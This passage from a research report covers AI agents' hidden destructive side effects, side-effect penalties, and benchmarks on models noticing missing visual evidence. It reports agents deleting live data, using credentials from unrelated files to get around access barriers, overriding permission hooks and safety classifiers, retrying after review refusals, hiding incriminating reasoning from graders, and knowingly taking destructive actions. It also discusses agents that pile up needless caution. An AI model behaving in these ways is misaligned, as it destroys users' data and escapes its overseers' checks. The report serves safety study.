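| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

OpenAI had trained the last model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI designed the test to measure whether that training had worked, so the jump from 0.76 to 0.88 may overstate the improvement on other blind spots, such as links and tokens. A score of 0.88 also doesn't mean that the model destroys something in 12 percent of ordinary tasks, since most offer far fewer chances to do so.

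The improvement didn't continue with every release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, points out that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor at avoiding accidental destruction of data. In simulations of everyday use, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol took "severity level 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The category includes more than deleting data, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from deletions.

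## Precautions when an action's effects are not reported back

Most of the agents in those incidents could have found the danger with one or two harmless commands. Careful system administrators have a routine for commands whose full effects they won't see, and a software agent can follow it too:

1. State what the action takes for granted.
2. Check those assumptions with commands that only read.
3. List everything the action could touch at most.
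4. Rehearse it without effect.
5. Make a copy, and confirm that it restores.
6. Act on a small part first.
7. Read the state back.

The first four steps change nothing, so the agent can give up at any of them and leave no damage to repair.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server by deleting the pictures from its test website. The company's developer remembers that there are about 12,000 pictures, taking up 40 gigabytes. The agent doesn't know that one subfolder is a link to the live website's pictures, that a colleague added files this morning, that the nightly backups are stored on the same disk, or that an accounting program reads one of the files on the first of each month.

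The agent lists its assumptions: the folder belongs only to the test site, nothing in it leads elsewhere, nobody needs the files, and a backup exists. Each can then be checked. But "nobody needs the files" is too vague to make anyone think of the accounting program, and the agent can't list an assumption that never occurs to it.

**Read-only checks.** A folder listing that marks links shows that the subfolder is a link, so the agent leaves it out. A list of open files shows only the programs using the folder now, so on the 14th of the month it misses the accounting program. The agent also has to be right that a command only reads. The Prisma comparison that emptied a live database sounded harmless.

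To list the most it could affect, the agent asks what would happen if all its assumptions were wrong. Its permissions let it delete anything on the disk, including the live pictures and the backups. Like a reachable set on the road, this list is much larger than the likely damage, but it shows that one bad command could destroy the data and the backups together. The list covers only the server, so it leaves out effects elsewhere, such as those of a program that copies every deletion to a second machine.

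An agent can rehearse an action before taking it. Many tools have a dry-run mode that prints what they would do. If a deletion tool has none, the agent can select the same files with a command that only lists them. Suppose the list has 12,214 files, and sorting by date shows that 214 are from that morning. The agent asks a colleague about those 214, and the colleague moves them before the deletion. A rehearsal can mislead if the real run behaves differently. For example, a listing command may stop at links that the deletion command follows.

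Last night's backup would be enough if the command deleted only the folder, but not if it wiped the disk, so the agent first copies the pictures to another machine. It uses an account that can't delete anything from that machine, and restores a few pictures to confirm that they open. At 100 megabytes per second, copying takes about 7 minutes. The copy protects against mistakes that every earlier step missed, including the one about the accounting file. It can't undo effects outside the files, such as an order that a customer placed elsewhere during an outage. If the company had a legal duty to erase the pictures, keeping a copy would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

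The agent could first delete 100 files at random and see whether anything breaks. If 1 percent of the files matter to some other program, the sample will miss all of them 37 percent of the time. If only one file matters, as here, that rises to more than 99 percent. Renaming the folder and waiting works better, because any program that needs a file in the folder will fail the next time it tries to open it, and restoring the name repairs the damage. Administrators call this a *scream test*. A one-day test still wouldn't catch the accounting program, and waiting until the first of the month would delay freeing the space by more than two weeks.

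After the deletion, the agent reads back the result by measuring the free space and counting the live site's pictures. If free space grew by 300 gigabytes instead of the expected 40, the deletion removed something else too, and the agent can restore it if it has a copy. This check can only detect damage in the places where the agent looks. A service may also keep listing items it has deleted, as Railway did.

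The agent has now done everything on the list, and the accounting program will still fail on the first of the month. If the company keeps the copy until then, somebody can restore the file in a minute.

The whole routine might take 15 minutes, not counting the scream test. If an agent runs 200 commands in a session and four of them could destroy something, the routine would take an hour for those four or 50 hours for all 200. The agent therefore has to sort actions by whether it can undo them, and a destructive command wrongly sorted as harmless skips every check. When the agent can't tell whether it can undo an action, it should assume that it can't.

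### Judgement or permissions

All seven steps rely on the agent to carry them out. An agent that is wrongly certain a folder is disposable has little reason to check it, so it is likely to skip the check just when checking would have helped. Precautions built into the agent's surroundings don't depend on its judgement in this way.

An account that can delete only the test site's files would have protected the live pictures even if the agent had never noticed the link, because the operating system checks permissions at the files' real location. But somebody has to work out the right permissions for each task, and the agent stalls whenever the task needs more. It may also try to get access another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file.

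OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a test of this behaviour. Each run starts in a simulated workplace just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Still, a narrow credential protects much less if the model can find a broader one in a nearby file.

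Real use shows the same tendency at a far lower rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around broken permission hooks, which are programs that check an agent's actions before they run. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together with cases of working around safety classifiers, these made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A rate just below that would mean nearly 1,000 cases in 10 million completions.

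Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, can undo a mistake that nobody foresaw. However, it uses extra storage and keeps data that the owner may have had good reason to destroy. It also helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deleted an accounting file that no program opens for two weeks, nobody would notice in time. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect a file that the agent overwrites, unless the service keeps old versions.

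Confirmation takes people's time and attention. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, the user spends 50 minutes on them. Many users will stop reading and approve everything. If only four of those requests are for commands the agent can't undo, asking about just those four takes one minute. But even a careful user can't judge a request to delete "volume 7f3a", because the user then has the same blind spot as the agent. The request should state what the volume holds, which site uses it, and where the nearest copy is.

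Human reviewers can get bored reading requests, so a second model can review them instead. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the Auto-review feature has another model judge certain commands before they run outside the agent's restricted area. In a test where Auto-review had just refused a command, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. But if the reviewing model sees only the command and the agent's account of it, a link that appears in neither is hidden from the reviewer as well as the agent.

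Together, these precautions can also make an agent too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has a section, "Keep caution from piling up", for agents that request needless approvals or hold back routine work. Delayed deletion and narrow credentials reduce this problem because they leave fewer irreversible actions, and so fewer that need a person's approval. It makes sense to set those up first and require confirmation only for the irreversible actions that remain.

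### Penalising side effects

Some researchers have tried to build the caution into the agent's goal, by subtracting a penalty for side effects from its reward. This would spare designers from listing every vase that a robot mustn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

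The choice of baseline state, s′, strongly affects the agent's behavior. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of the small grid worlds from Krakovna and colleagues, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If s′ is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing only at its last step, and they project both that state and the current one forward to catch delayed effects.

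Their measure of d is *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, without randomness, R is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the action has made unreachable.

If an agent has two identical copies of a project, A and B, and can rebuild either from the other, there are four possible states: both exist, only A exists, only B exists, or neither does. After deleting A, the agent can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. After deleting both, it can no longer reach three of the four, so the penalty is 0.75. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

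*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the states with a set G of extra goals:

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

V_g(s) is the best score the agent could still achieve on goal g from state s. Suppose one goal gives a point for having A at the end and another gives a point for having B. Ignoring the time that rebuilding takes, deleting A alone gives no penalty, and deleting both gives a penalty of 1. The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming *more* able to achieve the extra goals. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test with the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of both measures that counted only losses, but left it alone under versions that also counted gains.

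With the last-step baseline, both measures avoided the bad behaviour in all three of the main grid worlds. Even for such small puzzles, the agent had to estimate reachability between pairs of states (or values for the extra goals), and it needed a perfect simulator to supply the result of doing nothing. The researchers also tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each combination. Krakovna and colleagues say exact relative reachability isn't practical for anything more complex.

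They also assume that the agent receives the full state at every step, which a tool-using agent almost never does. Suppose the agent in the example knows only about A, but its command also deletes B through links in A's folder. The agent represents two states, A present and A missing, and believes it can rebuild A, so it calculates a penalty of 0 for an action whose true penalty is 0.75. Raising β doesn't help, because β multiplies a penalty of 0.

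The penalty may even discourage the agent from checking the folder. If the agent lists the folder and finds the links, its calculated penalty for the same deletion rises from 0 to 0.75. An agent that maximizes only its reward minus the calculated penalty does better if it never lists the folder.

One fix is to average the penalty over the agent's belief. If the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the folder leads to B, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. With β at 100, that subtracts 3.75 from its reward, which can make a quick check worthwhile. Averaging also removes the agent's reason not to look, because looking may raise or lower the penalty but leaves it unchanged on average. This works only if the agent already considers B possible. Alternatively, a designer could train the agent in a simulator and calculate the penalty from the simulator's full state, while the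 agent sees only its usual text. The agent might then learn to check folders before deleting them, at least where real folders resemble the simulated ones.

Published work has mostly addressed other problems. The open problems that Krakovna and colleagues list include better baselines and larger environments, but not hidden state. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) does use a POMDP, but the hidden part is the goal the agent should pursue. This gives the agent a reason to keep its options open until it learns the goal, though it doesn't help the agent notice that it has already destroyed an option.

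### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is uncertain how the world works. The agent holds many world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, so it never needs the full state. It selects models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models.

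An agent might assign 90 percent probability to a model in which the folder is self-contained and 9 percent to one in which it is linked to live data. Deleting the folder at once earns 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, while listing its contents first earns 0.95 under both. If the agent has to consider enough models to cover 95 percent of the probability, it includes both and lists the contents first. If it only has to cover 80 percent, it considers just the first model and deletes the folder at once.

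This much pessimism would discourage the agent from trying anything, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action when a plausible estimate of the reward the mentor would get is sufficiently higher than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own.

They prove that, for a given kind of event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not be the one to cause it, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The designer doesn't have to describe the event precisely, but the agent's set of models must include ones in which such an event leads to disaster. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

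The agent's own commands are part of its history, so it can treat running a particular deletion for the first time as unprecedented even if it can't see the result. This protects against some hidden effects, but the protection weakens once a precedent exists. If the mentor has deleted similar folders and destroyed something undetected each time, the agent's history contains deletions with no visible harm, so the agent inherits the mentor's blind spot.

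The approach also has practical drawbacks. Planning over such a large class of models is far beyond any real computer, so the agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody can deploy. It needs access to a competent mentor, especially at the start. An agent pessimistic enough to be safe will also avoid many good new ideas, because they are unprecedented too.

### How laboratories test for destructive actions

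Laboratories can't offer a proof like that for a language model, so they test the models. OpenAI's test for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, uses realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions are ambiguous, some resources look alike, and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

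| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy reduced the measured rate of destructive actions to zero in the three older models, so a written instruction did as much here as a new generation of training. Users get the policy by default. However, the table doesn't count needless confirmations, so a model that asked about everything would score very well. It also omits the number of runs. If there were 200 in the destructive category, a measured rate of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

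OpenAI's product page for Astra describes an internal computer-use test that includes deleting data. It reports that Astra had unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 percent less often than Claude Fable 5.1. The figures in the table work out to a smaller improvement over Sol, 82 percent without the policy and 63 percent with it, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the test.

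OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated process broader permissions than the task required. The graders judged the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so part of the drop could reflect fewer signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning rather than less misbehaviour. A test for deletions can avoid this problem by comparing the files before and after each run, since whoever built the simulated workplace knows everything in it.

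Some destructive actions don't come from a blind spot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Showing the model more of the folder wouldn't prevent such actions, but giving it a credential with narrower permissions might.

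According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, artificially strengthening the internal patterns linked to calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening those linked to frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. If that holds for other models, making an agent write down its assumptions before it deletes anything may help even when the list is incomplete, because it makes the agent deliberate.

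## Testing whether models know what they cannot perceive

An agent that lists its assumptions before deleting a folder can list only the ones it has identified. A model that interprets camera images has the same problem. A photograph of a parked truck looks the same whether or not a child is completely hidden behind it, so no model can be trained to tell the two cases apart from the photograph alone. At most, the model can identify that the image doesn't show what is behind the truck.

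A model can infer that it has a blind spot from its equipment, from signs in the input, or from unexpected results later. A car without a rear camera, for example, can't see behind itself, whatever its other images show. Signs in the input include the edge of a truck that blocks the view, a blurred patch, or a missing file. An unexpected result might be that a tracked pedestrian vanishes, or that a deletion frees far more space than it should have.

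General-purpose models usually have little information about their equipment, because they are trained on pictures from many different cameras and prompts rarely specify where the current camera is mounted. Most tests also consist of a single question, so models can't discover a blind spot by comparing their predictions with later observations. The published tests therefore mostly measure whether models detect signs in the input that something is missing.

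### Noticing, saying and predicting

Suppose a video of a tumbling die ends before the die stops, and someone asks a model which number landed face up. A good model would notice that the video doesn't show the result and say that it can't tell. If asked, it would also predict that a few more seconds of video could change its answer.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may notice that the die is still moving and answer "four" anyway. It may decline to answer only because it declines half of all questions. Or it may say it is unsure but wrongly predict that more video wouldn't help. If a test scores only the reply, its results don't show whether a model that answers "four" noticed that the die was still moving.

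### Missing images and missing parts

Models often fail to notice that an image is missing, which should be the easiest gap to notice. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures in 20 categories without supplying them. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the non-existent images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind testers commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis based on missing medical images, its most common answers included heart attack and melanoma.

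An image can also go missing by accident, when an upload fails or one program in a chain drops it. Software can check whether an image is attached, so designers don't need to rely on the model to detect that one is missing.

A wrong image is harder to catch. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten openly available models a blank image, an unrelated image, or an image of the right kind that was not the one the question was about. Before any extra training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45 to 88 percent of cases. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) used a separate image-matching model to check whether the image fit the question before releasing an answer. This and some further checks reduced unsupported answers to about 6 or 7 percent.

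Models can also fail to notice that something is missing even when they are given the right picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 452 real photographs, removed one essential part from each, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked whether that part was visible. People correctly answered "not visible" 98 percent of the time. Nine models released in 2026 did so between 40 and 70 percent of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 47 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 70. On the unedited photographs, every model was right at least 94 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that the models based their answers partly on what objects like bicycles normally have. Nothing is hidden in these pictures, but a model that assumes a missing handlebar is there might also assume that the road hidden behind a truck is empty.

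Luo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. This helped every model, but 44 to 85 percent of the original errors remained. There is some reason to discount such a report, since the three real detectors the researchers tested could barely distinguish the edited photographs from the originals.

The newest models still make most of their simple mistakes with images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, although only 58 percent of the questions included an image. In 16 percent of the cases where a model failed a question, the mistake involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping another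 or drawn over.

Longer reasoning barely helped with images. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on all four tries. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut this score from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision questions. More reasoning can't easily repair a mistake the model made when it first read the image.

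The models also gave little warning of their mistakes. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4 percent of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the cases they failed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the doubt was a useful signal. Every question had an answer, so the exam can't show whether a model would decline when it should.

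### Declining to answer

Testing whether a model knows what it cannot perceive requires questions that can't be answered from what it sees. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to generate 1,404 matched pairs of questions about videos. One question in each pair has a definite answer and the other does not. In 202 pairs, the unanswerable question comes with a video in which a wall hides the outcome. In 500, its video stops before something unpredictable, such as a tumbling die, has settled. The remaining 702 keep the video intact but ask an impossible question about it.

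They scored sixteen models with

score = accuracy × max(0, share of unanswerable cases declined − share of answerable cases declined)

where accuracy is the share of answerable cases the model got right. A model that always declines scores zero, and so does one that never declines. With an ordinary prompt, the best score was 0.292. A second prompt told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, which raised the best score to 0.568.

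| Model | Unanswerable cases declined, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable cases declined, second prompt | Answerable cases declined, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement is large, but its usefulness depends on how often questions are unanswerable. Half of the questions in the test were unanswerable. If only 50 of every 1,000 were, the model would correctly decline about 42 of those and needlessly decline about 40 answerable ones.

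With the ordinary prompt, the models recognised impossible questions far more readily than missing visual evidence, with a median gap of about fourfold. GPT-5 Pro, for example, declined 23.8 percent of the impossible questions about unpredictable scenes but only 0.4 percent of the questions about videos that stopped early. The median gap, calculated from the published rates for the sixteen models, was about twofold when a wall blocked the view and between seven- and eightfold when the video stopped early. The comparison is less fair for videos that stopped early, because many of the impossible questions about unpredictable scenes contain nonsense that a model can spot without watching the video, whereas those paired with the walls ask for details that even a clear view wouldn't show. Some models may also have taken a question about an unfinished video as a request for a forecast.

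The fourfold figure is also approximate because it comes from an earlier round of evaluation than the table, and some rates differ considerably between the two rounds. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about 32 percent of unanswerable cases in the earlier round and 49 percent in the later one.

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested occlusion with computer-generated rooms. They placed one piece of furniture in front of another and asked, for instance, whether the hidden object was to the left or right of something else. Every question included "Cannot determine" as an option. They measured the precision of each model's abstentions (the share that were warranted) and their recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained).

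| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% |

None of the eight models exceeded 55 percent on both recall and accuracy on answerable questions. Yet they did well when asked directly whether the hidden object was visible, so they could often tell that it was hidden but still gave its position. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its recall from 8.4 to 30.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2 to 54.7 percent.

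A narrow instruction can also keep a model from mentioning something it is able to report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung. The models almost always reported the emergency when asked for all significant findings, but GPT-4o reported it in only 8 percent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a smaller test with that same narrow instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always reported the emergency and GPT-5 never did, though only nine of GPT-5's responses could be compared.

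The models may have just been following instructions. That fully explains the results of a stricter version, in which they were told to mention nothing except the nodule. It is less convincing for the ordinary request, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung. The experiment shows that a model not mentioning a hazard is weak evidence that it found none, though it doesn't involve a perceptual blind spot, because the emergency was in the text. A second model that reviewed each report for omissions found all 24 missing emergencies in one test, and raised 3 false alerts in 24 cases with no emergency.

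### What the missing evidence would change

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) directly tested whether a model can predict the effect of a missing input. They withheld one of two inputs, such as a film's poster or its plot summary, and asked the model to answer, to predict the answer it would give with both inputs, and to judge whether the input it had was sufficient. Then they supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed.

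Ten models each did four tasks with each input withheld in turn, which gave 80 conditions. In 78 of them, the model's answers changed more often than it had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

| Task | Predicted changes (median) | Actual changes (median) | Changed answers the model had flagged as resting on insufficient input (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot or poster | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
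| Type of mathematical function, from formula or graph | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text or drawing | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving questions, from three of six cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

The gap between the first two columns is partly due to how the researchers measured predictions. A model counted as predicting a change only if it named a different answer. Suppose a model gives "thriller" a 40 percent chance of being its final answer and three other genres 20 percent each. By those odds, its answer should change 60 percent of the time, but "thriller" is still the most likely answer, so the test would record no predicted change. Even a model whose probabilities were exactly right could therefore have a predicted rate of zero.

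The prompt also told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that hint, two models' rate of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, still well below the actual rate.

The last column is a fairer measure, because a model can say that its evidence is insufficient without knowing what the missing evidence would show. On the film task, models flagged only about one in seven of the answers that later changed. In the two mathematical tasks, both versions of each problem contain the same information, so the models were right to call one version sufficient. Their answers changed because they misread one of the versions, so they failed to predict their own unreliability.

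Models did best on the driving questions, which used real images from cameras around a car. The prompt for these questions named the missing cameras, so the models didn't have to infer the gap from the images. This may be why they flagged more of the changed answers, although the tasks differ in other ways too. Even so, in the median condition, the models claimed that the available views were sufficient for about 41 percent of the changed answers. The task has only 55 questions, so these figures are rough.

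Models are better at choosing a more informative view than at recognising that they need one. Zhang and colleagues showed models rooms from angles that made the smaller of two objects look larger, or made equal ones look different. When asked which of five views would be best for comparing the objects' sizes, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9 percent of the time. When it had only the misleading view and could abstain, it abstained 16.7 percent of the time. A careful viewer can sometimes work out the true sizes from such a view, so abstaining isn't always the right response, but GPT-5.4 answered according to the misleading appearance in 61.1 percent of cases.

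### Ignorance, silence or guessing

The models may fail these tests because they don't detect that they are missing information, because they detect this but don't report it, or because training and scoring have rewarded them for guessing.

Some of the evidence that models detect unanswerable questions without saying so comes from their internal activity. Pramono and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell answerable from unanswerable cases. When they trained it on one type of case and tested it on another, its scores for Qwen3-VL 8B ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 depending on the two types, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe worked about as well on unanswerable cases where the model had confidently given an answer. It also transferred between blocked videos and impossible questions about unblocked ones, so it wasn't simply detecting the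 wall that blocked the view.

These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best-performing layer for each combination. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up a distinction the model never uses. To test whether the pattern associated with unanswerable cases affects the model's behavior, Pramono and colleagues added it to the model's activity while it was answering. With the prompt that encouraged "I don't know", adding patterns from the blocked and related cases raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL 8B declined *answerable* questions from 11 to 75 percent. This shows that the pattern can make the model decline, but not that the model normally uses it to judge whether it has enough evidence.

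Luo and colleagues got a similar result for the missing parts. A probe on the same Qwen model scored 0.89 to 0.94 at separating edited from original photographs, while the model's immediate answers scored 0.82. But they caution that the probe may have detected traces of the editing rather than the absence of a part. *Mirage Probes* (2026) applies the method to answers that may not depend on the image. Nobody can tell from a reply alone whether the model used the image, so the researchers infer it by comparing replies with and without the image.

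The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that they often don't express doubt. Among the unsupported answers that Pramono and colleagues examined, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt before answering in 24 percent of cases and showed no sign of doubt in the rest. Across the six models they examined this way, 87 to 99 percent of the unsupported answers included invented observations, such as an object's path behind the wall. A model that describes a path it never saw may well not have detected that the view was blocked.

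For misleading angles, the knowledge seems to be missing altogether, in which case better prompting can't bring it out. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe could easily read from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which object looked larger in the image, but did barely better than chance at reading which one was really larger.

Guessing explains some of the rest. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model that thinks it has probability p of being right should answer only when

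p − c(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > c/(1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Zhang and colleagues instruct models to choose "Cannot determine" when they can't decide reliably, but don't specify a penalty for wrong answers. Answering despite a 50 percent chance of error and answering only when that chance is 5 percent or less could both be reasonable interpretations of the instruction.

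Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages the same habit. They prove that the most a model's average training loss can improve by using the image is

I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the answer to a certain type of medical question is "no" 90 percent of the time. A model that ignores the scan and gives "no" a 90 percent probability has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question, and a model that reads every scan perfectly has a loss of zero. If the wording alone settles the answer, there is nothing to gain from looking. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering without one.

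Popular tests have also rewarded models for answering questions about images they never received. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six image benchmarks without the images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, so a developer who optimised for these scores would have had no reason to train it to point out missing images.

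The format of a test can't explain everything, though. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 600 of their questions without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 56.7 percent of the unanswerable occlusion questions, compared with 56.0 percent when it had options.

Whether the problem lies more in what models say or in what they perceive probably depends on the kind of gap. When a wall blocks the view or a video stops early, a one-sentence instruction makes some models decline to answer far more often, with few needless refusals, so much of the problem in these cases is in what they say. Gemma 4 E4B is an exception, since it declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered when given the same instruction. When a part is missing or the viewing angle is misleading, the models seem to get the picture itself wrong, so permission to say "I don't know" is unlikely to help much.

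### Newer models, and models that act

Most of the tests that remove or hide evidence used models that are no longer the strongest available.

| Test | Strongest or newest models tested | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon | Reading what is visible |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Noticing a missing part |
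| Javadov and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 | Predicting the effect of missing input |
| Shin | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mentioning unrequested hazards |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | Declining when the view is inadequate |
| Pramono and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 Pro | Declining when the outcome is hidden |
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Noticing an absent image |

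Perception is improving fast. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 percent on vision questions and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4 percent, so failures from misreading a picture may already be less common than the older tests suggest. But models don't necessarily become more willing to decline as their perception improves. With the ordinary prompt in TRAPSBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but declined fewer of the unanswerable cases.

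These results have little relevance to a self-driving car that uses geometry to mark hidden space, because its planner doesn't use a language model to judge whether the view is blocked. They are more relevant to driving systems built around vision-language models and to software agents that work from screenshots.

Even there, a model's answers are an imperfect guide to its behaviour. A robot that wrongly says "left" may still move its camera before reaching for the object and correct the mistake from what it sees next. But a test question also draws attention to what is hidden. A robot carrying out a task has to notice the gap without a hint, and Shin's results suggest that a narrow task makes models less likely to mention other hazards. The text-only agents in HiL-Bench could stop and ask questions while they worked, but they never asked about many of the gaps.

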